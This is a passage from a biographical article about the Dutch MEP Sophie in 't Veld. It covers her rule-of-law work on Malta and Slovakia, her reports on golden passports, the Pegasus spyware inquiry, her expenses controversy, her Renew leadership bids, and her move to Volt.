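In 't Veld said European pressure had produced results. In the European Parliament's *Malta and Slovakia*, she cited the arrest of the Slovak suspects with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, and Malta's first steps towards changing its laws. The arrests are good evidence for police cooperation but little evidence of MEPs' influence.

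The Maltese case escalated in November 2019, when police arrested a prominent businessman and the prime minister's chief of staff resigned. In 't Veld led an urgent mission to Malta in December. Prime Minister Joseph Muscat had promised to leave office the following month, but after meeting him she told reporters that he should go at once (Balmer, 2019, *EU parliamentary mission head says Malta PM should stand aside now*, Reuters). The delegation saw the delay as a "serious threat to the integrity of the investigation". In Agence Europe's *MEPs report on findings of their mission*, she called the Commission's response "very timid" and complained that the European Council had ignored the Parliament's request to discuss Malta.

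Muscat stayed until January. MaltaToday's column *'Biased' is as 'biased' does* ridiculed In 't Veld for calling her delegation politically neutral while she sat beside Roberta Metsola, an MEP from Malta's opposition party. This was a fair criticism of the choice of delegates. In 't Veld later replied that the group included all political families and monitored successive governments led by different parties, which is a better defence of the group as a whole than of that press conference.

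Malta opened a public inquiry at the end of 2019, after the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set it a deadline. In July 2021 the judges concluded that the state bore responsibility for the murder because it had created a culture of impunity. This confirmed the central concern of the MEPs' resolution, although the Council of Europe probably did more than the MEPs to bring about the inquiry. In 't Veld kept writing to Muscat's successor, Robert Abela, about the case, and he answered the group's questions in November 2021.

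Slovakia at first seemed to be a success. Prime Minister Eduard Heger and his justice minister discussed their court reforms with the group in July 2021. But Robert Fico, who had resigned as prime minister after Kuciak's murder, returned to power in October 2023, and his government set out to abolish the special prosecutor's office that handled high-level corruption. MEPs objected at a meeting in December that the change could derail existing cases, but the Slovak parliament abolished the office. The group was still monitoring Slovakia in June 2025, when its new chair, Sophie Wilmès, met Fico, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament delegation responsible for monitoring democracy and rule of law*.

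### Citizenship for investors

The practices MEPs wanted Malta to end included the sale of passports. Foreigners could become citizens in return for large payments and investments, and a Maltese passport gave them the right to live anywhere in the EU. Cyprus and Bulgaria had similar schemes. Other countries sold residence permits, usually called golden visas.

In 't Veld was rapporteur for a second legislative initiative on this subject. Parliament adopted it on 9 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, by 595 votes to 12, with 74 abstentions. MEPs asked the Commission for a law that would phase out golden passports by 2025, with an EU levy on the investments in the meantime. They wanted strict background checks and common rules for golden visas. They also demanded that both kinds of scheme close to Russian applicants immediately.

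Malta objected that each state decides who its citizens are. In 't Veld replied that a government selling its own citizenship also sells rights in 26 other countries, which have no say and receive none of the money. The Commission did not propose the law, but it took Malta to the Court of Justice. In April 2025 the Court ruled that a member state may not grant nationality, and with it EU citizenship, in direct exchange for payments or investments. Cyprus and Bulgaria had already closed their schemes, so the judgment achieved the main aim of her report without the law.

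### A last attempt at an agreement

In 't Veld returned to the 2016 proposal at the end of her mandate. In the autumn of 2023, her group tested a small version of it with the other institutions. MEPs discussed five countries with the Commission in November and held a hearing in February 2024, but the experiment went no further. She blamed a lack of interest from the Council.

She was also rapporteur for the Parliament's response to the Commission's 2023 Rule of Law Report. MEPs adopted the response on 28 February 2024, again asking for an expert panel, a formal agreement and a direct link between the report's findings and sanctions. They also wanted deadlines for governments to carry out the recommendations, and a scoreboard showing which countries obeyed court judgments.

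In its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2024), the Commission rejected all three of the old demands. It offered an informal contact group instead of a formal agreement, because it thought negotiations on an agreement might get stuck on procedure. It also argued that an automatic link to sanctions would limit its freedom to react to events during the year. That is a reasonable point about timing, but without the link the Commission can describe a serious problem and do nothing about it, which In 't Veld had wanted to prevent since 2016.

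### The spyware inquiry

Pegasus is phone-hacking software that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The operator can then read even encrypted messages, copy photos and passwords, track the phone's location, and switch on its microphone and camera. Unlike a traditional wiretap, which records calls from the day it starts, Pegasus also gives access to years of stored material.

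In July 2021 the Pegasus Project, a group of more than 80 journalists working with Amnesty International, revealed how governments had used Pegasus spyware against journalists, activists and politicians. Wahl (2023), in *EP Recommendation on Lessons Learned from Misused Spyware*, reports that more than 50 countries used Pegasus for such surveillance. The Parliament set up its committee of inquiry, PEGA, in March 2022, with the Dutch Christian Democrat Jeroen Lenaers as chair and In 't Veld as rapporteur.

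A committee of inquiry can invite witnesses, ask for documents and visit countries, but it cannot force anyone to testify. Governments may withhold information on grounds of secrecy or national security, and many did. Poland's government refused to meet the delegation to Warsaw in September 2022. The European Pirate Party's *Pegasus spyware* (2023) also reported persistent political pressure from the accused governments. In 't Veld therefore had to rely heavily on journalists, technical researchers and victims, which exposed her to the objection that she was presenting allegations as findings.

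In 't Veld published her draft inquiry report in November 2022, before the other groups had amended it. Her most disputed demand was an immediate moratorium on the sale and use of spyware. The EU would lift the moratorium country by country once governments met strict conditions. Lenaers opposed a ban because he considered spyware useful against terrorism and other serious crime. The final text dropped the moratorium but kept the idea of conditions.

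The committee's findings, in the European Parliament's *Spyware* release of May 2023, distinguished between the countries:

- **Poland:** The government used Pegasus as part of a system for watching the opposition and its critics, in order to stay in power.
- **Hungary:** Spyware belonged to a deliberate campaign against media freedom and free expression.
- **Greece:** MEPs saw no overall authoritarian strategy, but occasional use for political and financial gain. The government had weakened legal safeguards that were fairly strong in principle.
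- **Spain:** The courts were independent, but questions remained about 47 targets. Researchers had identified 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement, and the authorities had acknowledged court approval for only 18.
- **Cyprus:** The country had served as a major export hub for spyware.

MEPs recommended that police use spyware only in exceptional cases, for a fixed purpose and a limited time, with a judge's approval. They wanted authorities to notify targets afterwards, as well as anyone else whose data the authorities had collected. They also proposed an EU Tech Lab to examine phones for traces of hacking. Before using spyware, countries would have to investigate past abuses, bring their laws into line with European standards and enforce export rules.

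MEPs also asked for a common legal definition of national security. Under the EU treaty, national security is each member state's responsibility, and governments cited this to resist EU involvement. But if a government can classify the surveillance of an opposition leader as a national security matter, no court or committee outside the country can easily check whether it was lawful. In 't Veld argued for EU action on the grounds that such abuse threatened European democracy, since elected governments also make EU law.

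On 8 May 2023 PEGA approved its findings by 30 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, and its recommendations by 30 to 5, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted the recommendations on 15 June, the day before In 't Veld announced that she had left D66. The vote was 411 to 97, with 37 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Spyware* release. In its *EU* statement, Amnesty International welcomed the vote but argued that even full implementation could not protect people from tools like Pegasus, and called for a ban.

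### What happened after the inquiry

The recommendations were not binding, and In 't Veld had warned after the committee vote that "not one government has really been held accountable". In November 2023 the Parliament criticised the Commission for failing to follow them up with legislation. Its *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* passed by 425 votes to 108, with 23 abstentions. Five groups, from the centre-right to the radical left, supported it.

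In its 2024 reply to her rule-of-law report, the European Commission said it was working on a non-legislative text to clarify how EU privacy law applies when governments invoke national security. It also pointed to the European Media Freedom Act, which restricts the use of spyware against journalists and has applied in full since August 2025. The act allows such surveillance in serious criminal investigations, and it gives little protection to the politicians, lawyers and activists who were also victims of spyware. The EU still had no general law on spyware in 2026.

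Poland changed course most clearly, because voters replaced its government in October 2023. The new parliament opened an inquiry, and in April 2024 the justice minister disclosed that the previous authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people. In Greece, a prosecutor cleared the state agencies in July 2024, but four people linked to the sale of Predator, another spyware program, went on trial in 2025. A Spanish judge shelved the investigation into the hacking of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's phone in 2023 because Israel would not cooperate, then reopened it in 2024 with new evidence from France.

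In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with spyware from another company, Paragon. The users included an Italian journalist and activists who rescued migrants at sea.

### Artificial intelligence

Her record on artificial intelligence is thin compared with her work on surveillance in general. In 2020 she and several Renew colleagues questioned the EU's data protection authorities about Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photos from the internet so that police could identify people by their faces. The authorities answered that European police would probably break EU law by using the service.

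From 2020 to 2022, In 't Veld was a substitute on the Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, which studied the subject but did not make laws. Its chair, fellow Renew member Dragoș Tudorache, became one of the two lead rapporteurs on the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. In 't Veld was neither a rapporteur nor a shadow rapporteur on the act.

The AI Act covered a subject In 't Veld had long worked on, the mass surveillance of people not under suspicion. On 14 June 2023, the day before the spyware vote, the Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have banned live facial recognition in public places. The final law, which MEPs approved in March 2024, allows police to use it for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. She had no formal role in negotiating that compromise.

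## Renew leadership bids, the move to Volt and the end of the mandate, 2019–2024

In 't Veld headed the D66 list for the fourth time in the election of 23 May 2019. The party took 7.1 per cent of the vote, less than half its share in 2014, and two of the 26 Dutch seats, down from four. The second seat went to Samira Rafaela, a newcomer. The Dutch lower house's record of the new MEPs, Tweede Kamer (2019), lists In 't Veld as a resident of Brussels, which had already caused her trouble during the campaign.

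### The daily allowance

On 6 May, seventeen days before the vote, the journalist Ton F. van Dijk reported in the magazine HP/De Tijd that In 't Veld received money for hotel nights in the city where she lived. The Dutch public broadcaster NOS covered the story the same day, and SMN News' *Dutch European Parliamentarian Faction Leader 't Veld (D66)* (2019) reprinted the article.

The Parliament paid every MEP a flat €320 for each day of official business in Brussels or Strasbourg, provided they signed an attendance register. According to its website, the money was for hotels, meals and other costs, but MEPs did not have to account for how they spent it. In 't Veld told van Dijk that she had 134 such days in 2018, 47 of them in Strasbourg. The other 87 brought her €27,840. Van Dijk multiplied that sum by fifteen to estimate that she could have received €417,600 over her whole time in the Parliament.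 The estimate is rough because it assumes the same attendance and rate every year. It also includes the part of the allowance meant for meals.

In 't Veld replied that she had living costs in Brussels whatever her official postcode. She said she used the allowance to cover the extra cost of working in the Netherlands, where she went every week. In her view this left her no better off than colleagues who lived there and paid for hotels in Brussels.

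In 't Veld had written that she paid for any hotel stays out of the daily allowance, but van Dijk found that she had charged three Dutch hotel nights from 2018, costing €583 in all, to a separate allowance of €4,513 a month for general expenses. He also pointed out that she paid about 25 per cent income tax as a Brussels resident, while her D66 colleagues in the Netherlands faced the Dutch top rate of 52 per cent.

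Van Dijk did not identify a rule that In 't Veld had broken. The Parliament made no exception for MEPs who lived in Brussels, so the fault lay largely with the daily allowance itself. But In 't Veld had spent years demanding that public institutions explain themselves, and her explanation of the hotel bills did not match her own accounts. The accountant Depoorter later certified in *Attest van bevindingen* (2022) that her office expenses for 2021–22 followed the rules of both the Parliament and D66. The certificate covers the monthly allowance but not the daily one.

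### Two attempts to lead Renew Europe

After the election, President Emmanuel Macron's party joined the liberals, and the ALDE group became Renew Europe. With 108 MEPs, it was the third-largest group in the Parliament, according to Renew Europe (2019). In 't Veld, who had been a vice-chair of ALDE, stood to lead the new group.

Macron's party brought 21 MEPs to the group, which gave the French a strong position among much older liberal parties. Macron's choice for leader, the former minister Nathalie Loiseau, withdrew after newspapers printed remarks from a private briefing in which she reportedly called Guy Verhofstadt, the outgoing leader, "an old git with pent-up frustrations". According to Reuters' *Macron suffers setback in EU parliament as party pays price for gaffes*, she dismissed the quotations as fiction, but her reported plans to overhaul the group had alarmed members already wary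 of Macron's influence.

Bloomberg's *Macron's Candidate Quits Race to Lead Centrists in EU Parliament* reported that the French put up nobody in her place, although they were the largest national contingent. An official in Macron's office told Reuters that the French were concentrating on other posts to avoid seeming to have a "crushing grip" on the group.

They backed Dacian Cioloș instead, a former Romanian prime minister and European commissioner whose party was also new to the group. According to Business Review, the Spanish party Ciudadanos and parties in Germany and the Netherlands also supported him. The Dutch party was presumably the VVD, the only other one in Renew. A Swedish candidate dropped out before the vote, and on 19 June Cioloș beat In 't Veld by 65 votes to 41, according to Agence Europe's *Dacian Cioloș elected president of liberal group at European Parliament*. SeeNews'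 *Romanian ex-PM Ciolos elected leader of Renew Europe group in EP* gives the result as 64 to 42.

If all 21 of Macron's MEPs voted for Cioloș, the rest of the group split 44 to 41 in his favour. In that case, in 't Veld nearly matched him among the other parties, but she could hardly win against a united French delegation.

She got a second chance when Cioloș resigned on 2 October 2021 to lead his party in Romania. Four days later Stéphane Séjourné, a close adviser to Macron and the head of the French delegation, announced that he would stand. He was in his first term, while she was in her fourth. Szczepanski (2021) wrote in *Renew : Stéphane Séjourné wants to present a united front* that Séjourné would have to convince colleagues that his candidacy was not a French "putsch".

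The contest lasted less than a week. On 12 October, the deadline for candidacies, the group met to hear both candidates. In 't Veld described in her speech what she would have done as leader, then withdrew. According to Hansens in *Stéphane Séjourné alone in race for presidency of Renew Europe group*, she said she could not unite a majority behind her and wanted to preserve the group's cohesion. Séjourné won the leadership unopposed a week later.

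The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Renew Europe becomes a strong French voice* gives a blunter explanation, that In 't Veld was too polarising to hold the group together. The French shared this concern and had found a reliable ally in Cioloș. This judgement carries some weight because the foundation is close to Germany's Free Democrats, one of the older liberal parties that might have been expected to prefer her.

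Those parties won most of the other posts. Malik Azmani of the VVD became first vice-president, and members of ALDE's parties took six of the seven other vice-presidencies, a result the ALDE Party welcomed in its *Renew Europe Group leadership update*. But Macron's party now had the leadership as well as the chairs of three parliamentary committees or subcommittees, which Eunews said had caused some discontent. When Séjourné left for the French government in January 2024, Azmani considered standing but decided against it, to spare the group a vote on the rivalry between what Eunews (2024) called its "two souls". That left another French MEP, Valérie Hayer, as the only candidate. In 't Veld's personality may have lost her votes, but Azmani, a less combative Dutch liberal, got no further.

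### Her argument about power in the EU

In 't Veld wrote two short books, *The Scent of Wild Animals* (2021) and *Naakte Macht* ("Naked Power", 2023). She argued that the European Council, where the heads of government meet, was gaining power without parliamentary control.

She set out the argument in an online meeting with Volt members in July 2023. According to the Dutch journalist Chris Aalberts, in *Sophie in 't Veld voelt zich thuis bij Volt*, she thought that the Parliament was good at making law but powerless as a watchdog, and that government leaders were making more and more decisions behind closed doors and hardly accounted for them to anyone.

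Her main example was the choice of the Commission's president. In 2014 the political groups each named a lead candidate before the election, and the candidate of the largest group, Jean-Claude Juncker, got the job. In 2019 the government leaders chose Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been a lead candidate, so voters had no way of knowing that she might become president. MEPs could have rejected her but approved her by a narrow majority, so the Parliament itself gave up some of its influence.

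The 2016 deal with Turkey on returning migrants is a stronger example. In 't Veld said it did not fit within the EU treaties, and she expected the same of an agreement with Tunisia. The Parliament never voted on the Turkish deal. Asylum seekers challenged it, but the EU's General Court ruled in 2017 that it could not review the deal. Although all the leaders had announced it together, the court held that they had acted for their own countries and not as the European Council.

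In 't Veld considered the European Council's accountability too indirect, because citizens have no direct influence on what the leaders decide together. Defenders of the Council usually argue that each leader answers to a parliament at home. That parliament can dismiss its own prime minister, but it has no power over the other 26 leaders and often does not know what its own leader agreed to in the meeting.

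She wanted MEPs, who can only remove the whole Commission, to be able to dismiss a single commissioner. She also wanted to end the rule that every country supplies a commissioner. She admitted that such changes were unlikely, because the government leaders would have to agree unanimously and had no interest in doing so.

### The letter to D66 members

On 16 June 2023 In 't Veld told the chair of D66 that she was leaving the party after thirty years. She explained her decision to the members in an open letter, *Brief aan de D66-leden* (In 't Veld, 2023).

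Her first complaint was that D66 put national politics before Europe. She wrote that the party still spoke warmly about the EU but used European issues as bargaining chips in The Hague. It sometimes gave up its federalist positions for ones that left Europe to national governments, and it had even begun to use caricatures of "Brussels" that she was used to hearing from other parties. As evidence of neglect, she pointed out that the European delegation had last addressed a party congress in 2017.

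D66 joined a coalition government under the VVD's Mark Rutte that same year and was still governing with him in June 2023. Coalition parties have to compromise, including on Europe. In 't Veld acknowledged this difficulty but thought it was a reason for D66 to show more of its own character. She also complained that the party had failed to put people in influential European posts. Coalition compromise is a weaker excuse for that, because D66's partners in The Hague had no say over how much it invested in Brussels.

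She also wrote that the party's leaders had ignored her ideas, had not responded to her two books and had produced no vision of their own. She found the preparations for the 2024 campaign, which had already started, nearly invisible and without a clear message. D66's leaders could have replied that she had led the 2019 campaign, in which the party lost half its seats.

The third reason was moral, and she said it weighed very heavily. She wrote that in recent years the party had dealt inadequately with misconduct (she used the broad Dutch term for behaviour that crosses personal boundaries). Victims were left without support, she wrote, and the new procedures for a safe workplace fell short in practice. She said she had raised this often and forcefully, without any meaningful response. She deliberately gave no details because she wanted members to discuss these matters inside the party and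 not in the media, so readers outside D66 could not judge the accusation from her letter.

In 't Veld also mentioned many years of friction between D66's internal democracy and the wishes of its leadership. The party's members choose their lead candidate, and she wrote that people inside and outside the party had urged her to stand again. Aalberts thought her move to Volt looked opportunistic at first sight, since she had no future at D66 and Volt offered an alternative, but her meeting with Volt's members convinced him that she was sincere.

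D66 responded with a short statement of regret. DutchNews' *D66's Brussels stalwart Sophie in 't Veld moves to Volt* (2023) quotes the party leader, Sigrid Kaag, as saying that much still had to be done in Europe for democracy, cooperation and a "radical, pro-European approach". Kaag's quoted words closely matched In 't Veld's programme but did not address her complaints.

### Volt's three-month rule

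Volt, founded in 2017, campaigns with one programme in many countries. Its social-liberal and federalist ideas were close to those In 't Veld had defended at D66. She wanted to stand for its Dutch branch in 2024, but the branch's rules prevented this.

Volt Netherlands required candidates to have been members for three months before it advertised the vacancy. For the 2024 election that meant joining by February 2023, so In 't Veld, who joined a year before the election, was four months late. The board could grant an exemption, but more than eighty members, including several local and provincial politicians, asked it not to in a letter published in *Tijd dat Volt Nederland bewijst een echte partijdemocratie te zijn* (Aalberts, 2023). They said the rule existed to build ties with the party and discourage opportunism, and that she was welcome to stand in 2029.

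The board refused the exemption in July and turned down one other request at the same time. A spokesman told Brussels Signal (2023) that an exemption would place someone above the rules, and that Volt had promised "new politics" and had plenty of talent of its own. In 't Veld's spokesman said the outcome had come as a shock. She later told The Irish Times that the rule was a good one because it stopped "random idiots" from joining a party just to stand for election.

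The refusal was consistent with what Volt's members had decided, and it did no visible harm to Volt Netherlands, which won two seats in June 2024 without her. It was a serious loss for In 't Veld, since either of the first two places on the party's list would probably have kept her in the Parliament.

In 't Veld's move to Volt put her in an awkward position in the European Parliament. Volt's only elected MEP, the German Damian Boeselager, sat with the Greens, while she belonged to Renew with D66 and the VVD. Aalberts reported some discussion about whether she could stay in Renew after leaving D66, but she remained a member until the end of her mandate. The Parliament listed her national party as "Independent" from 16 June 2023 to 14 May 2024 and then as Volt Netherlands, although she had announced her move eleven months earlier.

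### Asylum reception and sanctions

Staying in Renew allowed In 't Veld to finish her work as rapporteur for a directive on the reception of asylum seekers. The directive sets minimum standards for needs such as housing, health care and schooling while people wait for a decision. The Commission had proposed it in 2016, but disagreement between governments over the rest of the asylum system delayed it for years. It passed in April 2024 as one of ten connected laws known as the migration pact.

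The directive requires governments to let most asylum seekers work within six months instead of nine. It also generally limits those who move on to another EU country without permission to the reception benefits needed for a basic standard of living. Other laws in the pact were much harsher and expanded the use of detention at the EU's borders.

In 't Veld found the asylum pact "a big dilemma". She told The Irish Times that she would have voted against all of it if she had followed only her heart and conscience. She called it "ugly", but thought it might be the last real chance to reform asylum policy for years. She accepted a compromise she disliked, unlike in 2012, when she took her name off the report on the American passenger data agreement. This time she had more to lose by refusing, because her own directive improved some conditions for asylum seekers.

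Her other file was a directive on violations of EU sanctions, which the Commission proposed in December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. EU countries adopt sanctions jointly but enforce them separately, and some treated a violation as a crime while others imposed only an administrative fine. A company could therefore look for the country with the mildest penalties.

The directive makes serious violations a crime in every country it covers. These include making money available to people on a sanctions list, failing to freeze their assets and hiding who really owns property. The most serious offences carry a maximum prison sentence of at least five years, and companies face heavy fines. Humanitarian aid is exempt. MEPs approved the directive by a large majority in March 2024. National police and prosecutors still enforce the law, but they now work from the same list of offences.

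She had less success with the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of electronic communications for which she was a shadow rapporteur. The Parliament and the Council never agreed on it, and in 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The Belgian candidacy

EU citizens may stand for the European Parliament in the member state where they live. After the Dutch refusal, Volt's Belgian branch approached In 't Veld, who had lived in Belgium for almost thirty years. In October 2023 she announced that she wanted to lead its list, according to Belga News Agency's *Dutch MEP wants to head Belgian Volt list in European election*. The branch chose her at the end of the month. In early April 2024 Volt's European party elected her and Boeselager as its joint lead candidates for the whole EU.

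Few Belgians knew her, and Volt had played no significant part in Belgium's previous European election. Belgian parties with seats in parliament receive generous public funding, while private donors may give a party no more than €500 each. In 't Veld complained that the system was "completely designed to keep all new parties out", and that pollsters and the media largely ignored newcomers. Being a sitting MEP did not help her much, since it was Dutch voters who had elected her four times.

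Belgium divides its voters by language, and In 't Veld stood in the Dutch-speaking electoral college. On 9 June 2024 Volt won no seat, with about 0.9 per cent of what was almost certainly the Dutch-speaking vote, so its share of the whole Belgian vote would be smaller. In 't Veld received 7,635 personal votes. A party needed at least 5 per cent in the college to win a seat, so even a much better campaign would probably have failed.

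Volt won five seats elsewhere, three in Germany and two in the Netherlands. Its new MEPs preferred the Greens to Renew, the group in which In 't Veld had stayed. Volt's Dutch leader, Reinier van Lanschot, told Brussels Signal (2024) that the party should not join a group that took too little action against parties like the VVD, which was about to govern with the far-right PVV.

### After Parliament

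In 't Veld's mandate ended on 15 July 2024, five days short of twenty years after she took her seat. She had told Volt's members the summer before that whatever she did next would be "something in Europe". Her work up to 2026 has included roles with two organisations in Brussels. One is CDT Europe, the European branch of the American Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, including limits on government spyware. The other, Defend Democracy, works on threats to democracy from foreign governments, domestic politics and technology.
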